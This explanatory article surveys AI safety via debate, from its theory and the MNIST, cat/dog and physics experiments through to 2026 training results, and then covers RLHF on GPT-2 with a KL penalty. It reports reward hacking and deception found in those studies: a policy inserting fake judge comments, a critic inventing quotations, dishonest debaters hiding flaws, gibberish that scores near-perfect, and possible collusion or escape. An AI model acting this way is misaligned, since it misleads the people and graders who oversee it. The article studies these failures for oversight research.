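If every statement has ten plausible replies and a debate lasts six statements, there are a million possible debates, and the judge reads one. That debate can still be good evidence about the rest, because Bob chose the attack he thought most likely to succeed. If Alice survives his best attack, she would probably have survived the others. Similarly, an amateur can watch two professionals play one game of Go and guess which is stronger without understanding their moves.

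This reasoning assumes that Bob can find the best attack. Irving gave the example of a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world that has exactly one. Alice can say there are none and challenge Bob to point to one. If Bob is too weak to find it, the judge will accept a false answer. The vacation example is also simpler than a debate between strong agents, since a strong Alice would foresee Bob's reply about expedited passports and choose a better argument.

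Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's points, whereas debaters in human competitions lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. This keeps debates short but works badly when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and his co-authors suggested that Alice state her confidence in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if she has overstated it. Readers of the paper soon replied that even a careful Alice will overstate some points by chance, and Bob can attack those.

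### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and his co-authors used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, to work out how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. They replaced the person with a program, H, that reads the question and the debate and outputs yes or no. H has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n, such as n³. For an input of length 50, n³ is 125,000, while 2ⁿ is about a million billion. The agents have unlimited computing power.

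Without help, H can answer the questions in the class P, which are those a program can answer in polynomial time. This is like supervised learning from people's own answers.

If an agent proposes a solution and H only checks it, H can handle the class NP, the questions for which a program can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. This setup is analogous to reinforcement learning from human judgments, as with the backflip. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, illustrates NP with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but checking one group takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. Whether P and NP are different was still an open problem in December 2026.

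With two agents, Alice chooses a statement x to get a yes, and Bob chooses a reply y to get a no. Alice can force a win if some x succeeds against every possible y. Each further statement adds another "there is some" (∃) or "for every" (∀):

| Statements before the verdict | Condition for a yes | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
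| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps if its state at each step can be described reasonably briefly.

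*AI Safety via Debate* proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer.

The short proof relies on a standard result that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be rewritten in the form shown in the last row of the table, with polynomially many statements and a polynomial-time H. Alice chooses the value after each ∃, Bob chooses the value after each ∀, and H picks the winner. If the answer is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob chooses, and if the answer is no, Bob can win whatever Alice chooses. With perfect play, therefore, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

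For example, Alice and Bob could debate whether some x, either 0 or 1, equals every possible y, which is also 0 or 1. Alice picks x, then Bob picks the other digit as y. Alice loses whichever digit she picks, so the answer is no, and the judge only has to compare two digits.

### Catching a false count of primes

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can expose a lie in a calculation too long for the judge to repeat. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, and the parts have to add up to seven. At least one part must then be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice divides that range in half again, and so on:

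| Alice's claim | True count | Range Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 4 primes from 0 to 7, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 1 from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 1 from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 is not prime, and 15 is | Neither is prime | 15 |

After four challenges, Alice has to defend 15 as a prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. If Alice had hidden the extra prime elsewhere, she would have ended up defending some other number that isn't prime. If she had said six, Bob would have had no winning challenge.

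The judge does some addition and checks one number. Doubling the range adds only one challenge, so about 100 challenges are enough for all the numbers up to 100 binary digits long, of which there are more than 10³⁰. The agents still have to know the correct counts, which could take an impossible amount of computation for a range that size.

Irving and his co-authors stressed that the complexity arguments are "analogies only". The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and agents with unlimited computing power. They didn't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. But the analogy gave them hope that human supervision need not limit what a safely trained system can do.

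Debate also works badly for some ordinary questions. Alice and Bob can settle a dispute about a long simulation by repeatedly halving it until they find a single step they disagree about. But if each step involves chance, Alice can choose a series of outcomes that are each plausible but together almost impossible. Irving and his co-authors left this problem unsolved.

Even an average is awkward to debate, because the agents would need about 33 rounds to settle the average height of everyone on Earth by repeatedly halving the population. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described a shortcut: pick one person at random and penalize a debater by the square of the difference between its answer and that person's height. A debater then does best by stating the true average at once. Irving had no settled answer for judgments such as a feeling, after reading years of weather records,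 that it will rain tomorrow. Machine learning is good at this kind of judgment, so debate could lose to less safe methods if it can't use such judgments.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in early 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the team tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Those pixels represented the few arguments a person can consider, and the whole image everything the agents know.

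The researchers first trained the judge on randomly chosen non-black pixels, then kept it fixed. In each game, two players, one honest and one a liar, saw the whole image and took turns revealing one non-black pixel. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. A computer search, rather than a trained player, chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would respond.

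In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the judge chose between that digit and the true one. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. In the harder version, the liar committed to nothing and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. Averaged over who moved first, the judge reached the right answer this often:

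| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate without commitment | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate with commitment | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Commitment helps the honest player, who then has to rule out only one false digit at a time. For example, if the image shows a 5 and the liar has claimed a 6, the liar may reveal the curve at the bottom, which both digits share. The honest player can reply with pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank. Without commitment, the liar can wait to see which pixels are revealed and then push the judge toward whichever wrong digit fits them.

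Moving second was also an advantage. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4 percent of games when it moved second but only 51.0 percent when it moved first. The most successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. This was probably because the rules didn't let the honest player reveal a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

The experiment supports the central claim in one very simple setting, where truthful evidence was available and the honest player knew the answer. It didn't test whether agents would learn to be honest, since the researchers assigned the roles. It also didn't test human judges.

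### Cat or dog?

OpenAI also built a website where people could play all three roles. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge doesn't see. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles to mark parts of the image, but each can reveal only one pixel, which is always genuine.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, says the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would have more green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around it. Bob needs another lie to answer this, and each new lie has to fit everything he has already said. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

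Revealing one pixel is usually enough, because the threat of revealing a pixel also discourages lying. If Alice lies about a pixel's color, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he effectively admits that she is right.

In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player usually won, though OpenAI published no count of the games. According to OpenAI's post, also titled *AI Safety via Debate*, players usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions to be fair to the liar, since people find it hard to construct a detailed lie. AI systems may find it easier, so the result is less reassuring about them.

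An informal debate among experts went less smoothly. Before a judge who didn't know the field, Irving and another debater debated whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP. Irving argued the honest side. The judge misunderstood how Irving had framed the question but spoke so little that nobody corrected the mistake, which made Irving's case much harder to win.

By 2022 Irving had changed his mind about the original design, in which the judge stays silent until the end. He told Filan that the judge obviously needs to ask questions and say what they currently think. This also gives a dishonest debater more information about how to manipulate the judge. Irving thought the benefits outweighed that risk, because he wouldn't feel safe with a method that worked only if a malicious debater didn't understand people well.

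### What could go wrong

*AI Safety via Debate* discusses ten reasons to worry, including that people may believe whatever they want to hear. If the judge already accepts Alice's false answer, Bob's refutation may depend on facts that both agents know but the judge rejects. The complexity argument implies that debate works well with a good enough judge, but not that people are good enough. Irving and his co-authors suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, selecting or training better judges, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

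In his 2019 interview, Irving suggested one way to test debate for bias. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names got more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In a debate about such a résumé, one agent could warn the judge to ignore the name, but the other could use the name to make the judge uneasy. If the verdict depends on the name, debate has failed, and researchers can detect this without knowing whether the applicant is any good.

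People may also be unable to follow the debate. Irving and his co-authors imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1,729, and Bob defends the lemma. They narrow the dispute to one logical step, which the judge may be able to check without knowing what all the words mean. Alice has committed to where the first mistake is, so she can't keep moving her objection.

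*AI safety via debate* expects this example to leave readers uneasy and doesn't claim that it would work with real people. In its proposal, if a debate is too hard to settle, the winning agent should say so and prove it. Bob could challenge this by showing that a short debate can settle the question. Rewarding admissions of ignorance too readily would make debate useless, but the paper considers honest ignorance acceptable and a successful lie potentially disastrous.

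Debate might also produce weaker agents, since part of a network's capacity would go into arguing instead of finding the answer. Developers might then prefer a less safe method that doesn't have this drawback. "AI safety via debate" replies that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, so a strong system might do it anyway. It adds that people might not want answers nobody can explain, and that a safe system could be worth a slightly longer wait. These replies are weakest when developers are competing.

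Training could also go in circles. Once both agents are honest, they may lose the ability to expose lies, and then one of them can start lying and win for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this, as it did for the first AlphaGo.

Finally, training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. "AI safety via debate" relies mainly on the opponent to counter this danger, since the opponent can win by exposing an attempt at manipulation. The paper also proposes keeping statements short, so that Alice would need several to manipulate the judge and Bob would have time to warn the judge. Neither defense helps if the first successful manipulation lets a dangerous system escape human control.

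### How debate relates to amplification

In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same class of problems, PSPACE. Complexity theorists can define this class either through games of polynomial length between two opponents, as in debate, or through questions that split into subquestions to a polynomial depth, as in amplification.

The parts of amplification and debate also correspond. The model that answers questions in amplification is like Alice, and the step that combines the answers is like the judge. The step that chooses subquestions is like Bob but is trained differently. In the basic version of amplification, a network learns to ask what a person would ask, whereas Bob learns to ask whatever is most likely to expose a mistake.

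This gives debate an advantage when people don't know what to ask. A group assessing job applicants may never think to ask whether an applicant's name is influencing them, but a debater can point it out. Debate can also be much shorter than amplification. Two statements are enough to find the best of 1,000 vacation destinations, because Alice names one and Bob names a better one if he can. Amplification would have to keep splitting the list, which takes about ten levels if each question splits into two.

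But a debate that short works only if Bob knows all 1,000 destinations well enough to find the best reply. Alice also has a motive to keep defending a mistake from her opening statement, unlike the independent copies that Christiano and colleagues used. Using a new pair of agents at each turn would remove this motive, but the judge would then have to score every statement separately, which is harder than picking an overall winner.

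Irving and his co-authors saw ways to combine the two methods. Developers could train amplification's questioner to expose inconsistent answers, which would make the questioner more like Bob. They could also have debaters learn from statements that people wrote, as amplification learns from people's questions. The researchers expected other methods to exist and encouraged readers to look for them.

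## How debate has fared in tests since 2019

The debate theorem leaves open whether people are good enough judges, and in February 2019 Irving and Askell asked this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They described debate as an amplifier. A judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out can reach better answers than they would alone, but a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed will get worse ones, because the agents learn to confirm it. They guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they didn't know which side people were on.

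To find out without waiting for better language models, they proposed having people play every role, as in OpenAI's cat-or-dog game. They also hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters, amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals.

A test of debate needs questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, with a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The judge also needs some way to check the debaters' claims. Two people who saw a coin toss, for example, can't usefully debate the result before someone who didn't. The dishonest debater also has to be skilled, since an honest debater who beats a clumsy liar may still lose to a practiced one.

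### Physics questions at OpenAI

OpenAI ran debates of this kind in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a first attempt in which online workers read finished debates and picked a winner, but tended to rush. The team then brought in very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

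The team stopped looking for small statistical improvements and set a harder target: judges should pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes. If honesty has a real advantage in debate, it should win almost every time. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.)

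Dishonest debaters often avoided scrutiny by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them or changing the subject, so the team introduced a fixed structure. Each debater makes a short argument of two to four claims, the other objects to some of them, and the next round deals with a single objection. This continues until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle.

The new structure made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest side could switch meanings depending on which half of the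 argument was attacked, and the honest side had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment it made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate went afterward, so it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters can't be copied, so they went back and replayed the debate when an answer was surprising. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

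Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the main changes:

| What the dishonest debater did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoided the weak point | Each round covers one claim and one objection |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed what a word meant | Cross-examination |
| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs points |
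| Overstated a probability | Points depend on how accurate the probabilities are |

The last change matters because a judge who only picks winners rewards overconfidence. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent, that answer will look better than the honest answer of 98 percent 98 times out of 100.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Even with these rules, the team couldn't stop one dishonest strategy. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge, is prime. It isn't, and a quick test shows this without revealing its factors. Alice says it is prime because it has no factor below some number X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. She chooses X so that the two claims look equally plausible. Bob knows that one of them is false, but he can't say which. If he could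 always pick the right range, he could keep halving it until he had factored the number.

This simplifies an example from Barnes and Christiano, who doubted that it would fool a judge, since the judge might notice that Alice's claims are much harder to check than Bob's test. But they also gave a general method for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is about 50 percent likely to be true. She then argues that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these steps is wrong. She can split both steps the same way, using new uncertain statements, and the argument will still contain only one false step.

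After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps. Bob can say only that each step has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of being the false one. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the mistake about 1 percent of the time.

The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. If Alice has a sound argument with 1,024 steps, a dishonest Bob can insist that it has a mistake somewhere. Whether or not such an argument contains a mistake, nearly every step the judge checks will turn out to be correct. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem, and as far as they could tell, a debater could create it for every physics question they had studied.

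Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility years earlier. The new finding was that people could do this fairly easily in ordinary language. The original theorem avoids the problem by assuming the agents have unlimited computing power, which would let Bob find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes or still holds up despite a few of them.

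They thought many important decisions have no such argument behind them. A physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because of long experience with similar problems, but unable to justify it in steps a layperson can check. The same problem affects amplification when someone splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

### Two theoretical replies

Another weakness of the original theorem is that the honest debater may have to simulate an exponentially long computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They considered questions that a person could in principle settle by following a procedure of T steps, some of which require human judgment. They proved that an honest debater can win with work roughly proportional to T, even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power. The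 judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the procedure is.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole procedure, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The proof also covers judgments that involve chance, which the 2018 paper had left unsolved. For these, it assumes that a small error in the probability of any one judgment can't change the final answer much.

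The proof also assumes that the debaters can write out the procedure in steps a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains why this may be impossible. A model might reach an answer in a few steps that another AI can follow, while a version that people can follow would be far too long to write. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, so Alice can again hide a mistake in the rest.

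The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the problem in terms of computing power, saying that a dishonest debater with an efficient strategy can force the honest one to do a much harder computation. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way around this. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

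Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and one is false, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob says each step is 99 percent likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37 percent, so the argument doesn't support its conclusion. Alice would have to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong, but she knows no more than he does about which step is false.

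An honest Alice with 100 true steps can also run into trouble here. If each of Bob's estimates is only one percentage point too low, each error is hard to prove, but together they defeat her argument. The theorem therefore assumes that a stable argument exists, meaning one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. When one does, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent. An argument from several independent pieces of evidence is more likely to be stable than a long chain of deductions. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

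The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the honest strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first full test of the protocol with reinforcement learning and language models. They report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Stories the judge can't read

Many of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, in which nobody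 argues the other side.

In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates between humans and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. Longer debates between skilled human debaters went better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023). Judges were right in 84 percent of those debates, compared with 74 percent of consultancies. Debates between GPT-4 agents didn't show the same benefit. Michael and colleagues also warned that their debaters might have missed a dishonest strategy that works, or given up on one too early.

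Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters in 2024. Human judges who read debates about a story answered questions correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This was encouraging because more persuasive debaters could have misled them instead.

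But these judges couldn't read the story, so even one accurate quotation could be enough to answer a question. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of the improvement probably came from debaters finding evidence rather than from the judge following better reasoning. People supervising a stronger AI will often, like judges who have the text, have all the facts, but they won't be able to work out what follows from them.

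### Debates with nothing hidden

A DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate in 2024 on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, when that answer was randomly assigned. But on tasks where the debaters knew nothing the judge didn't, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

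This kind of consultancy is also easy to beat, because the consultant has to lie half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a harder baseline, in which people consulted a frontier model that argued for the answer it had chosen. Across two studies, giving human judges extra help produced no overall improvement over this baseline. The researchers knew of no published method that had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model.

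In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let the first model choose its own answer, then added a critic that could agree or disagree. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge. On a 100-point scale, the critic improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two.

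In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections independently. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic had said. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that developers could test for these differences before relying on debate.

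The latest results with human judges are modest but more encouraging than those with AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read debates between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy made no significant difference.

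The judges ended up only a little better than chance, since guessing between two answers gives 50 percent. Combining several judges by weighted voting brought accuracy to 65.3 percent, well below the 90 percent that OpenAI's team had aimed for in 2019. AI judges started much higher, at about 85 percent. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

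### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments asked finished models to argue. Training models through debate, as proposed in 2018, took much longer to test than its inventors had expected. Christiano later called this his big miscalculation. He had thought debate and decomposition would start to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was off by a factor of about 100.

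A 2023 attempt to train debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on questions about stories the judges couldn't see. In 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning on debates in which nothing was hidden from the judges.

In July 2026, Wells and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as judge (*Research update*). The solutions improved more than they did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn everything in harsh language. In longer debates it first agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. These results come from a single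 training run of each kind.

A month later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at DeepMind published a larger experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class for the debaters and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. One copy of the debater model, Alice, solves a problem, and another, Bob, criticizes the solution. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in Alice's favor, and Bob's is the remaining share.

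Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 60 percent of the way through training, she did this almost every time. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and training without Bob.

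The steadier accuracy is probably more useful than the extra two points. On tasks with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

Bob also tried to fool the judge. In early runs, he wrote very long criticisms and won almost every debate, so the team limited his criticisms to 150 words. The limit kept training stable but may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. When the team weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

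In the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a highly motivated defense attorney, and his arguments matter only for training Alice. The original proposal relied on honesty being the best strategy for both agents, but this method needs that to be true only for Alice. It fails if she and Bob cooperate to fool the judge.

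Debate is therefore a plausible defense against reward hacking when one AI system grades another, but the best evidence comes from competition mathematics, where every solution has a checkable final answer. The DeepMind team plans to try debate next on tasks without clear answers, such as open-ended research. A judge may find it much harder there to tell a sound argument from one that is only persuasive, and researchers will have no answer key for checking the judge's decisions.

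## Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences, 2019

Debate and amplification both depend on language models that people can train with their own judgments. In September 2019 Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu and five colleagues, including Irving, Christiano and Amodei, published OpenAI's first results on training a language model this way. They adapted the 2017 method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

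Ziegler and colleagues chose four tasks. In two of them, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book, and the continuation had to be cheerful in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles. The researchers called the results mixed. Labelers preferred the tuned models to the original GPT-2 on all four tasks, but the summarization models learned from the labelers' choices to copy sentences instead of summarizing.

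The team hoped the method would eventually do more than improve style. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post OpenAI published with the paper, says that learning a reward from people makes it possible to use criteria like "don't lie" in training a language model.

### Four samples and one choice

Training went like this:

1. GPT-2 received the beginning of a text and wrote four different continuations.
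2. A labeler picked the best one.
3. A reward model trained on many such choices until it could predict them.
4. PPO, a policy gradient method, trained a copy of GPT-2 to write texts that the reward model scored highly, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original GPT-2.

In the 2017 experiments, labelers compared two clips at a time. Reading a news article takes much longer than watching a two-second video, so for GPT-2 they chose among four samples to provide as much information as possible from each reading.

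The reward model gives each sample a score, r. If x is the beginning of the text, y₀ to y₃ are the four samples and b is the number of the labeler's choice, the loss for one choice is:

loss = −log [ exp(r(x, y_b)) / (exp(r(x, y₀)) + exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) + exp(r(x, y₃))) ]

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. With two samples instead of four, it is the comparison formula from 2017. If the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the predicted probabilities are about 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent. The loss is then 0.49 if the labeler picks the first sample and 2.49 if the labeler picks the third. Training lowers the average loss over all the choices.

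The reward model also started as a copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that outputs one score instead of a probability for every possible next word. Its training on human choices therefore built on what GPT-2 had already learned about language. The researchers trained it on each label only once to keep it from memorizing the labels. They then scaled its scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on text from the starting model.

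The policy generated two million texts during training, far more than people could read. The reward model scored each text as a whole, at its last token, so PPO had to estimate how much the earlier words had contributed to the score. The researchers tried to save computation by combining the policy and the reward model in a single network. This failed because the reward model overfitted: it had at most 60,000 labeled samples to train on, while the policy had two million texts.

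### The KL penalty

A reward model trained on GPT-2's ordinary writing may give a high score to something that no labeler has ever seen. To discourage the policy from searching for such texts, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

ρ is the starting model, π is the policy being trained, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ratio compares how likely the two models are to write the text y after the opening text x.

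Suppose the starting model would write a continuation once in 1,000 tries, and the policy now writes it once in 100. The ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. If the policy has made a text less likely than before, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. But the policy mostly writes texts it has made more likely, so the average penalty is positive. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own texts is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only if the two models are identical.

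Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty three purposes:

- It keeps the policy's writing varied, as an entropy bonus does in other reinforcement learning. (Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.)
- It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable.
- In the story tasks, it helps define the task. Labelers judged only the style, and the penalty kept the continuation coherent and on topic.

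Natasha Jaques and colleagues had already used the idea in *Sequence Tutor* (2016), where a trained model learned to earn a reward while staying close to its original behavior. One of their rewards was based on the rules of music theory.

Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. So for the story tasks, the researchers chose a target distance and had the program adjust β during training, by at most 2 percent at a time. The target was 6 for descriptive stories and 10 for cheerful ones. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so a distance of 10 is about 0.42 per token. At that distance, the policy was typically about one and a half times as likely as the starting model to choose each token it wrote.

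### What the best policy looks like

With the penalty in place, there is an exact formula for the policy that earns the most:

π_opt(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying each text's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the new probabilities.

Suppose the starting model can write only two texts, the first 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β at 1, the first text keeps its weight of 0.9, and the second gets 0.1 × e², or 0.74. The best policy writes the second text 45 percent of the time (0.74 out of 1.64). With β at 0.5, the second text's weight is 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46, and its share rises to 86 percent.

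The policy doesn't always write the better text because mixing the two texts gives a higher total once the penalty is subtracted from the reward. With β at 1, always writing the better text would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.3, for a total of −0.3. Leaving the starting model unchanged would earn 0.2 with no penalty. Writing the better text 45 percent of the time earns 0.90 with a penalty of 0.41, for a total of 0.49, the highest possible.

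Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explained why the penalty matters even if the reward model is perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy writes only the text with the highest score, or only the texts that tie for it. A model that answers every request for a cheerful story with the same sentence is not much use as a language model, even if the sentence is very good.

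Korbak and colleagues also read the formula as Bayesian updating, the revision of initial beliefs in light of evidence. The starting model's probabilities are the initial beliefs, the reward is the evidence, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight. On this view, staying close to the starting model is more than a safety measure added to reinforcement learning. They thought it contributed more to the method's success than reward maximization did, because maximizing reward alone ruins the model, while some related methods work well without reinforcement learning.

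The penalty applies to text that GPT-2 was unlikely to write, whether or not the text is true. GPT-2 often wrote fluent falsehoods, so a policy could stay very close to it and still mislead people.

### Gibberish with a near-perfect score

Ziegler and colleagues tested training without the penalty. Instead of human judgments, they used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive writing from negative. The policy soon wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" whatever the story was about. The classifier rated this text 99.97 percent likely to be positive.

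They then added an entropy bonus, which rewards variety but not closeness to GPT-2. The text became slightly more varied but was still gibberish. The policy needed the original model as a guide to what normal writing looks like.

Developers still use the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, gives essentially the same objective as typical of RLHF. But there is some doubt about how much the penalty helps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, compared with stopping training early, it lets a policy earn more of the learned reward at a given distance from the starting model, but no more of the true reward.

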